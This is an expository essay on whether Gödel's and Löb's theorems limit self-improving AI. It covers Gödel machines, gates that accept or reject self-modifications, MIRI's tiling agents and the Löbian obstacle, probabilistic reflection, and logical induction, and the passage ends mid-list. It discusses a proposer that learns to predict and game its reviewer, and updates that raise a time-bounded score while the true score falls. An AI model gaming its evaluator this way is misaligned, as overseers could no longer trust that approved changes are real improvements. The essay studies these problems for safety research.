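# Do Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit recursive self-improvement in AI?

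## What incompleteness means for a machine that improves itself by proof

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) applies the term only to systems that get better at improving themselves. A compiler that optimises its own source code doesn't qualify, because it might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. More recent writing, such as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also uses the term for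 the feedback loop that arises when AI helps with AI research.

A machine that improves itself needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Test suites and benchmarks are gates, but the strictest kind is a proof checker, which accepts a change only with a mathematical proof that it is an improvement. Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 proved theorems about what systems of proof cannot do, and these theorems might limit a machine that relies on proof to improve itself.

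### The theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. Here T is a formal system, and T ⊢ P means "T proves P". Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, so a system with enough arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. The formula Prov(⌜P⌝) expresses "T has a proof of P", where ⌜P⌝ is the number that codes P.

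All the theorems below require that a program can list T's axioms and that T contains enough arithmetic (PA suffices). Gödel's two theorems also require that T is consistent, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

Gödel showed in his first incompleteness theorem that there is a true sentence G that T does not prove. He built G so that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), which makes G equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T did prove G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and hence ¬G, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that T does not prove ¬G either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for it in 1936 by using a different sentence.

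Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: T does not prove its own consistency. In symbols, T ⊬ Con(T), where Con(T) is the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0=1⌝).

By Löb's theorem, if a system T ⊢ Prov(⌜P⌝) → P, then T ⊢ P. T can therefore prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only for sentences P that it proves anyway. Gödel's second theorem follows when P is 0=1, because a system that proved its own consistency would then prove 0=1. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy states Löb's theorem as the claim that a system cannot assert its own soundness, meaning that whatever it proves is true, without becoming inconsistent. That claim is a corollary of the theorem, since a system that proved the implication for every P would prove every P, including false ones.

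Gödel's and Löb's theorems describe what one fixed formal system can prove, so they apply to self-improvement only if a machine makes its changes depend on proofs in such a system.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful (*Gödel Machines*, 2003).

1. The machine starts with some policy for dealing with its environment, perhaps an ordinary learning algorithm. The policy need not be good.
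2. Its memory also holds a set of axioms. They describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designer knows about the environment (possibly just a range of probability distributions), the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own initial code. They also define its utility function, typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. There is nothing circular in code that contains its own description, since a program can include a routine that prints the program.
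3. A proof searcher runs alongside the policy. It tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of running time that matches its prior probability. An instruction can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule or recording an observed fact about the machine's memory, so no invalid step gets in.
4. The searcher looks for a "target theorem" about some candidate rewrite: u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep the present code and go on searching at time t), where u is the utility function.
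5. Once a proof turns up, a checking routine confirms that time t has not yet passed and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function, though a new utility function has to win by the standard of the old one.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to every rewrite for which the machine proves the target theorem. If the axioms are consistent, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another rewrite. This is because the right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of continuing to search, which already includes every alternative the searcher would find later. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false, and the machine would not have proved it.

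"Global" here means that the chosen rewrite beats waiting, for this searcher and these axioms, not that it is the best program there is. For utility to actually go up, the axioms must also be true, not just consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, if PA is consistent, then so is PA together with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", yet that system proves a falsehood. Similarly, a Gödel machine with consistent but mistaken axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. To put a value on further searching, the machine also has to reason about what its own later proofs are worth, and Löb's theorem obstructs that reasoning.

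Some target theorems may be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. The machine doesn't have to calculate the expected reward with and without the change, only show which is larger. That proof may be short, because installing the faster routine takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime and the gain lasts for the rest of it.

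### Useful changes that have no proof

Schmidhuber concedes two limits. Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful from the machine's axioms, so the machine will not make them even with unlimited computing power. One can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves any target theorem. Other useful rewrites have proofs that are too long for a real machine to find with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber replies to both points that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

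The reply is correct about proof, since a mathematician who starts from the same axioms cannot derive what they do not imply. But people seldom prove that a change will help before making it. A programmer swaps in a new routine, runs it, and puts the old one back if the results are worse. Schmidhuber's own earlier systems worked this way. Their "success-story algorithm" let a learner modify itself and, from time to time, undid modifications that had not been followed by a speed-up in reward. Learners using this method solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe, but they did so without proofs and therefore without the guarantee that a proof provides.

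A Gödel machine can also use evidence. It can record test results as theorems, and its probability axioms may then let it prove that, given those results, the expected reward from switching is higher. Much of human trial and error could be carried out within its proofs this way, but choosing the axioms is harder to do by proof. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the first intelligent beings noticing that PA has never produced a contradiction, concluding that it probably never will, and building that conclusion into their AI. A Gödel machine may also replace its axioms, but only after proving from the old ones that the replacement is useful. The reply therefore works only against a human who insists on proof.

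### From proof checkers to gates in general

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that no fully automatic gate can be right every time, even one less strict than a proof checker and less fallible than a test suite. They treat agents as programs and use a deliberately simple score, which is 1 if the program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate V takes the old program p and a candidate q, always halts, and answers "accept" or "reject". It is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

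Let p be a program that just outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now build a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

- it runs the gate on the pair (p, q), that is, on itself;
- if the gate accepts, q outputs 0;
- if the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has let through a change that improves nothing, and V is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has turned away a real improvement, and V is incomplete.

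For a gate of this kind, the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues point out. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property. The newer proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and the same method rules out some obvious workarounds. Suppose the gate only has to find one improvement in a list that contains one. The proposer can defeat it by putting at the head of the list a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if not, and filling the rest with copies of p. Letting the gate flip coins and err at most a third of the time doesn't help either, because an ordinary program can work through all the coin sequences and take the majority verdict. Keeping the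 gate's code secret stops a proposer from building the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

These results describe the worst case and don't predict what will usually happen. An ordinary improvement, such as a faster sorting routine, does not contain a copy of its own reviewer, as the construction does. A proposer that has learned to predict its reviewer comes closer to the construction, which Moser and colleagues see as the formal counterpart of gaming an evaluator. Their theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, because a person is not a program that always halts, but this doesn't show that human reviewers are reliable.

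A designer who cares most about safety can give up completeness and keep soundness. The Gödel machine does this, provided its axioms are true, but its gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every pair (p, q) that a proof-checking gate will accept by generating all possible proofs. No program can list all the pairs in which q really beats p, because some of the old programs score 0 by running forever, and watching a program for a finite time can't confirm that it will never stop. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, adding them to the list of accepted pairs would produce the complete list that no program can generate.

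Gödel's second theorem provides a concrete example. Suppose the old program searches through all the proofs in the gate's formal system T and outputs 1 if it ever finds a proof of 0=1, while the new program outputs 1 at once. If T is consistent, the old program runs forever and scores 0, so the new one is better. But proving this in T requires proving that the search never succeeds, which is Con(T), and T cannot prove that. A person who trusts T would make the swap without needing experiments to justify it. The example is contrived, and it depends on demanding strict improvement. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem under which the machine accepts any rewrite that it proves to be no worse. A gate using that theorem would accept this rewrite, since 1 is the highest score available. But the relaxed gate still can't approve some acceptable rewrites, and it also lets through changes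 that improve nothing.

### Time limits, and what they leave out

Real development pipelines avoid the paradox by limiting how long each candidate runs and how many candidates they consider. Under those limits, Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees. The gate runs every candidate for at most T steps (T is now a time limit), compares the scores, and returns the first candidate that beats the current program. It never accepts a program that fails to raise the score, and it always returns one that does if the list contains one. The self-referring candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0.

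But the score is now the bounded one, which counts only answers that are right within T steps. A second construction shows how far this score can diverge from the true score over repeated updates. The starting program gets all ten of its tasks right but idles past the time limit before each answer, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one slow correct answer fast and another slow correct answer wrong.

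| Update | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates. The bounded score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5, even though nobody is gaming the score and no program refers to itself. The fall is a real loss only if a late correct answer is still worth having, as it usually is for a proof or a drug design but not for a move in timed chess. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-running the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the drift in this example. They leave open how quickly a proposer that adapts to the re-evaluation schedule could make the two scores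 diverge.

### A bound on information

Some writers have claimed a different limit, which would hold whatever gate the machine used. It rests on Kolmogorov complexity, also called algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. On the SL4 mailing list, where people discussed superhuman AI, Matt Mahoney's *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008) listed several arguments against recursive self-improvement. One was that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater complexity.

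Taken literally, the claim that no machine can output one more complex than itself is false. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a message in which Peter de Blanc describes a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the original or simpler, so at some point a machine in the line outputs one more complex than itself. McCabe gives the correct version, which is that the complexity of an output cannot exceed the complexity of the program plus that of its input by more than a constant.

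Mahoney later worked out a formal model, which Yampolskiy reports. A program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with each program eventually doing better than the last at a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of Pₙ grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because P₁ and n are enough to reconstruct Pₙ, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. A million generations add about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

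The inference fails because Kolmogorov complexity measures how long a description has to be, not how long the computation takes. De Blanc's copying machines gain complexity at this same logarithmic rate without getting better at anything. Skill can also improve with almost no gain in complexity. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself. If one copy stopped after a single game and another after 10²⁰ games, their complexity would be nearly the same, because the number of games adds only about 66 bits, but nobody would expect them to play equally well. Mahoney's bound still holds however long a program runs, but it doesn't measure what the program gains from the computation.

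The bound applies only to a closed chain of programs that takes in no outside data, as Mahoney intended. In a September 2008 message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that use no information beyond what they had at the start. Mahoney conceded in the same message that the definitions in his draft paper do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that would do better with more running time. McCabe thought the whole issue moot, since the input to any real device is enormously complex.

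Yampolskiy offers an even shorter argument for a limit on self-improvement. If a program can solve a problem by rewriting itself, the rewriting is part of solving the problem, so the original program could already solve it. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of reasoning as the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" fallacy, the mistake of treating whatever a system might eventually bring about as something it can already do.

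A closed system does face Gödelian limits. No solver can determine, for every program up to a given size, whether it halts, if that size exceeds the solver's own complexity by more than a constant. More complexity does not necessarily bring more ability, as Yudkowsky notes, since adding random bits also raises complexity. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) treats the axioms of a formal system as a program for listing its theorems. Seen that way, a closed chain of theorem provers, each of which writes the next, amounts to a single formal system. If that system is consistent and has enough arithmetic, there are truths that no prover in the chain will ever prove, however many generations it runs, though a later prover may still find in a second a proof that would have taken the first one a century.

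## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

If one theorem prover writes another that proves something false, the error may do little harm. But if the second program is an agent that acts on its theorems, its builder needs a reason to believe them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent that acts on proofs can have such a reason. They refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. They call an agent "tiling" if its rule for acting lets it approve a successor with much the same design and goals, which can approve another, and so on indefinitely. A difficulty called the Löbian obstacle prevents the most straightforward proof-based agent from tiling.

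### The step that fails

In a simple version of the model, parent and successor reason in the same formal system T and share a goal G, such as that nobody gets hurt. Each performs an act b only if it has a proof in T that b achieves G. Otherwise it does nothing, which is harmless. Building the successor is also an act, so the parent needs a proof in T that building it achieves G. The obvious argument runs as follows:

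1. The successor's code lets it perform b only if it has a proof in T that b achieves G.
2. So if the successor performs b, then T proves that b achieves G.
3. So if the successor performs b, then b achieves G.
4. So the successor will do nothing that endangers G, and the parent may build it.

The parent can establish the first two lines by reading the successor's code. The argument fails at the third line, which infers "it is true" from "T proves it". Let P be the sentence "b achieves G". The parent needs T ⊢ Prov(⌜P⌝) → P for every act b that the successor might perform, but by Löb's theorem T proves this only where it also proves P. The parent can therefore trust the successor's judgement only about acts that T already proves will achieve G.

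Adding the missing implications to T as axioms would make things worse, because T would then prove that every act achieves G, including harmful ones. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a similar agent that departs from a default plan only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. With the extra axioms, the agent would prove that no plan is worse than its default.

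Checking one particular proof raises no such difficulty. If the successor prints out its proof that b achieves G, the parent can check it line by line and then has the proof itself. The trouble comes from approving proofs the parent has not seen, because knowing that a proof exists is not enough. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, the mathematician imagines an agent that wants to build a spaceship but must first prove that it won't blow up. The agent leaves the tedious details to a program it has proved correct, and the program reports that it has found a proof. The agent now knows that a proof exists, but it can't conclude that the ship won't blow up until it has checked every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out.

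### A proof of Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Write □P for Prov(⌜P⌝), and suppose T ⊢ □P → P. Gödel's coding provides a sentence L for which T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P), so L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P".

1. T proves L → (□L → P). T can also prove that it has this proof, and that proofs of A and of A → B combine into a proof of B. So T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P).
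2. T ⊢ □L → □□L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe. So T ⊢ □L → □P.
3. By the starting assumption, T ⊢ □P → P. So T ⊢ □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So T ⊢ L.
5. Since T proves L, it can also prove that it does. So T ⊢ □L.
6. Lines 3 and 5 together give T ⊢ P.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) reads □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of as proof, and finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief allow the same derivation once they contain self-referential sentences. The logic of knowledge also has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, so the agent would know every sentence, including false ones. In their usual form, these logics stay consistent because they leave out self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach considers that unrealistic, since people understand sentences like "If I know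 this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", and proposes relaxing the axioms instead. The obstacle therefore extends beyond mathematical proof, but it depends on idealisations. An agent that sometimes knows something without knowing that it knows it, as people probably do, would not get past line 2.

### Why the parent can't just predict

A parent that could predict everything a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. This is the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The parent therefore cannot avoid having to trust the successor's proofs by predicting each act and proving it safe. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains Vingean reflection as reasoning about a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep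 Blue expected it to play well without knowing which moves it would make.

The usual theory of rational choice does not cover this kind of reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility has to know the value of each option, which depends on what the agent will do later. *Vingean Reflection*, a report on the open problems after a MIRI workshop, gives the example of backward induction, in which an agent works out its best move in every later situation before it chooses the first. Formal proof at least lets an agent show that everything its successor does will have some property, without listing each act.

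### A chain of trust that runs out

A parent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every sentence P. PA+2 adds the corresponding axioms about PA+1, and so on. An agent that uses PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, because PA+3 includes the axiom "if PA+2 proves P, then P" for every P. That successor can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. PA has no such axioms about any system, so the chain stops after three rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and give the example of an agent that can rewrite itself only seven times.

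Starting the chain at an infinite level still allows only finitely many rewrites. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past the finite ones, and the first infinite ordinal is ω. The system PA+ω contains the axioms of PA+n for every finite n, so an agent that uses it can approve a successor at any finite level. But the agent has to choose a level, and if it chooses PA+1,000,000, the chain has a million rewrites left. Larger ordinals allow more such choices, but every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of this kind ends. Each successor can also prove less than its parent could, which is odd for self-improvement, although the successor might still be faster or better informed.

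### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares show what can go wrong when an agent simply trusts its future selves. Their example is an agent that wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or it can do nothing and face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. But the next self reasons in the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

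The argument for waiting requires only enough trust in the next self's conclusions, and a version of it also defeats an early attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities. An agent that reasons in ZFC, without an axiom that ZFC is trustworthy, can't complete the argument, so it presses the button. In this case, the Löbian obstacle prevents endless delay. A good solution has to let an agent approve a harmless rewrite of itself without also letting it put off its work forever.

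### Two ways to keep the chain going

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two constructions that tile without end. The first, due to Herreshoff, uses an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. In outline, Tₙ is PA plus, for every sentence P, the axiom that if Tₙ₊₁ proves P and no number from 0 to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then P. (ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice.) An agent that uses Tₙ can check those numbers one by one. When it finds no contradiction, it trusts a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, which trusts one that uses Tₙ₊₂, and so on. Every system includes all of PA, so no agent in the chain uses a system weaker than PA.

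The drawback is that each Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent, so the agents believe something that nearly all mathematicians think is false. If ZF did contain a contradiction, the extra axioms would add nothing once the sequence reached it, and the later systems would amount to plain PA. The agents therefore believe they are in a shrinking chain like the one from PA+3, only much longer. If ZF is consistent, no agent reaches a contradiction, and each would lose a bet that a search for one will succeed. According to *Vingean Reflection*, the agents are also subject to the procrastination paradox, because each believes that its successor will achieve the goal.

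Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true things but allow narrower trust. An agent using one of these systems can trust the next one about sentences of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds at t", if a computer can check each case. An example is "at no time does the AI destroy the world". The agent only needs to know that the next system is consistent, because if that system proved a false sentence of this form, the sentence would fail at some particular time, and the system could compute that failure and contradict its own theorem. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form, so the agent can't use this kind of trust to justify waiting.

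Fallenstein and Soares show that some goals about reward fit the form. If later rewards count for less, and the weights add up to a finite total that the agent can compute, the agent can bound how much the distant future could contribute. It can then compare two plans by checking longer and longer finite stretches of each. An agent built this way can justify an endless series of rewrites, but it has to change its formal system every time.

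The second construction in the 2013 paper is Fallenstein's and uses the same system for parent and successor. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and an axiom for every statement φ: if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1). The agent acts only on a proof that its goal will hold for the next κ steps. Suppose the parent builds a successor with the same system and rule. The successor acts only if the system proves that the goal will hold for κ steps, so the parent can conclude that the goal will hold for κ−1 steps after it hands over. Together with the step the parent takes itself, that makes the κ steps its rule requires.

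This does not force the agent to believe anything false about arithmetic. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so everything the system proves is true. If everything it proves is true when κ is 5, then the axioms are also true when κ is 6, and so on up through the whole numbers. But the agent acts as if its future had an unknown finite bound. For a goal like "nobody gets hurt", the bound makes no difference, because whatever holds for every finite number of steps holds forever. For a goal with no deadline, the agent has to allow for the end coming soon, so it presses the button. But it can't take account of an endless future even if it has one.

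Some peculiarity of this kind seems unavoidable. Weaver suspected this in 2013, and said in the 2014 interview that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had since proved a theorem that makes the idea precise.

Even when a chain of successors never ends, an agent can fail to trust itself in other ways. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and comes back to it a week later. The agent can conclude that it once had a proof, but because of Löb's theorem it can't conclude that the result is true. An agent from Herreshoff's sequence trusts a successor that uses the next system, but it doesn't trust itself as it is, so it wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code.

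### Acting on a warrant

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changes what the agent needs in order to act without changing its beliefs. He adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The agent may infer "A is assertible" from a sentence A, but not the reverse. With suitable axioms, the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the system doesn't prove that the theorems are true. Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits an act, "A is assertible" permits it too, so the spaceship builder can go ahead based on the program's report.

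Weaver's rule lets an agent act when it has proved "either A is true or A is provable" but can't tell which, because A is assertible in both cases. A simpler rule, under which "A is provable" permits whatever A permits, would not let the agent act here. However, Weaver's method requires the agent to give up the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or not, for sentences about assertibility. The axioms of arithmetic it starts from also have to be true. Weaver shows that if they are, no false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, but PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent would make 0=1 assertible.

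A parent that builds a successor has to approve all the successor's acts in advance, which is harder than acting on one report. Weaver suggests letting the successor think and supply theorems but not act. For successors that do act, he builds an endless chain of agents. Each agent has to prove that its act makes the goal assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for some number of layers. Each accepts one more layer than its successor, and the number of layers has no definite value, much like Fallenstein's κ. Weaver preferred Fallenstein's approach to the others available in 2014, and felt that "something essential is missing" from the way people had posed the problem.

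### Does the Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Löbian obstacle also applies to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Their agent with a default plan closely resembles his machine if the default is to keep running the same kind of agent. A Gödel machine considering a successor with the same axioms can't prove that the successor's axioms are consistent, because it can't prove that its own are. It could accept a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would face the same problem and need to weaken the axioms again.

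The machine also has trouble with the value of continuing to search, which is the other side of its target theorem. If its axioms were inconsistent, further search might turn up a "proof" in favour of any rewrite, which by luck could be the best one. The machine can't rule that out, so it can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search.

Fallenstein and Soares argue this in prose for a simplified machine, not as a formal theorem. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it describes only what follows once the machine has a proof. His examples of easy proofs look more doubtful. A proof searcher that runs twice as fast will find later rewrites sooner, but this helps only if those rewrites are improvements, and the machine has no general proof that they will be. In a finite, fully specified world, the machine could in principle work out everything its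 later self would do, but the Vingean principle rules out such detailed prediction when the later self is smarter.

### What the authors conclude

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not think the Löbian obstacle will stop anyone from building AI, and their announcement describes the model as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". They compare it to the theory of perfect chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is not nearly enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't explain even how to do that would be confused about the game. MIRI also thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied such agents because they were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

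They are interested in proof because a self-improving AI might make many changes to itself. If each of 100 changes carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the AI would have only about a 37% chance of getting through them all. Testing leaves some risk at every change, while proofs from true axioms do not, however many changes the AI makes. One commenter on the announcement doubted that this justified the research, because AI might take any of a vast number of forms and work on a single model was unlikely to be relevant to the one that people eventually build.

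The 2013 paper leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities could tile. A proof remains valid whatever the agent learns later, but new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion, so a parent can't simply assume its approval of a successor will still hold. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski has since sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

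## Replacing proof with probability

An agent that acts on proof has to prove in advance that whatever its successor proves is true, while one that acts on probability only has to think it likely. A gate that is allowed to err some of the time still fails in the worst case, but trust in a successor is a different problem, because Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove, not what a reasoner can believe with 99% confidence. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

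Löb's theorem does not carry over to a system that reasons about its own probabilities instead of its own proofs. Let □P mean "my probability for P is at least 99%". If the theorem held, the system could prove □P → P only when it also proved P. But the system proves that 0=1 is false, so it can also prove that it gives 0=1 a probability close to zero. That makes □(0=1) false, and an implication with a false first half is true, so the system proves □(0=1) → 0=1 without proving 0=1. With ordinary proof, Gödel's second theorem blocks this argument, because a consistent system cannot prove that it has no proof of 0=1. For probabilities, the usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at the step from □L to □□L, because a reasoner that knows its own probabilities only approximately loses a small margin there.

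This removes an obstacle but doesn't show that any agent tiles. To approve a successor, an agent has to describe its own beliefs without contradiction, trust beliefs it doesn't hold yet, and conclude that letting another agent act on such beliefs is a good decision. Researchers found a way to meet the first requirement in 2013 and the second in 2016, but their results on approving successors still depend on strong assumptions.

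### Knowing one's own probabilities

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Exact knowledge of one's own certainty leads to a similar problem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a short proof using a sentence λ equivalent to "I am not certain of λ". Suppose a reasoner who is certain of something is also certain of being certain. If the reasoner were certain of λ, it would be certain of being certain, and hence certain that λ is false. So it isn't certain of λ. But this is equivalent to λ, so the reasoner has proved λ and is certain of it after all.

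Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided the contradiction by giving up a little precision. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their reflection principle holds for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Here P(φ) is the probability the system assigns to φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) is the system's expression for that probability. If P(φ) is 0.7, the system is certain that the value lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but it need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

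Now take a sentence S equivalent to "you assign me a probability below 30%".

- If P(S) were 0.2, the system would be certain that P(S) is below 0.3. It would then be certain of S, so P(S) would be 1.
- If P(S) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(S) is above 0.3. It would then be certain that S is false, so P(S) would be 0.
- If P(S) is exactly 0.3, the system is certain only that the value is extremely close to 0.3. It can give a 30% chance to the value being a tiny bit lower and 70% to its being 0.3 or a tiny bit higher, which agrees with its 30% for S.

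The same reasoning excludes every value except 0.3. In other cases, the principle leads to odd beliefs. For instance, it forces P(λ) to be 1, while the system is certain that P(λ) is slightly less than 1. This belief about itself is false, although the error is smaller than any positive fraction the system can express.

Christiano and his coauthors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such probabilities exist, but no algorithm can compute them. This is because P gives probability 1 to everything the system proves and 0 to everything it refutes, and no program can separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones. The result also doesn't include a rule for choosing actions. To compare two acts, an agent must estimate what would happen if it performed each. Once it is certain that it won't perform one of them, probabilities conditional on that act are undefined, and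 the reflection principle doesn't constrain them. The principle also applies only to the system's beliefs at a single moment, so it gives no reason to trust later beliefs.

### Reasoning about equals

An agent that builds a copy of itself has to reason about something as capable as it is. If two programs each try to work out what the other will do by simulating it, neither finishes. If each could predict the other perfectly, one could do the opposite of what the other predicted, which is a contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids both problems by giving every agent access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle.

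The oracle takes a randomised program and a probability p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so random answers are allowed.

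With such an oracle, an agent can treat the whole world, including other agents, as one randomised program and choose the act with the highest expected utility. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two agents with the oracle each play heads half the time, which is the equilibrium strategy in classical game theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to players who learn about each other during play and eventually come close to an equilibrium. Some of these oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can repeatedly guess their answers and its guesses will eventually stop changing, although nobody can tell when they have stopped. According to the same paper, the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

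A parent could avoid that last problem by building its successor to use the parent's oracle. But the oracle also lets the parent accurately predict what the successor will do, and by the Vingean principle a real parent won't be able to do this for a smarter successor. Reflective oracles therefore explain how equals can reason about each other without contradiction, but not how a weaker agent can come to trust a stronger one.

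### A market in mathematical statements

A real reasoner is uncertain even about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms to be certain of all their consequences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm, set up as a stock market, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs.

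1. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ that day.
2. A theorem prover publishes more theorems every day.
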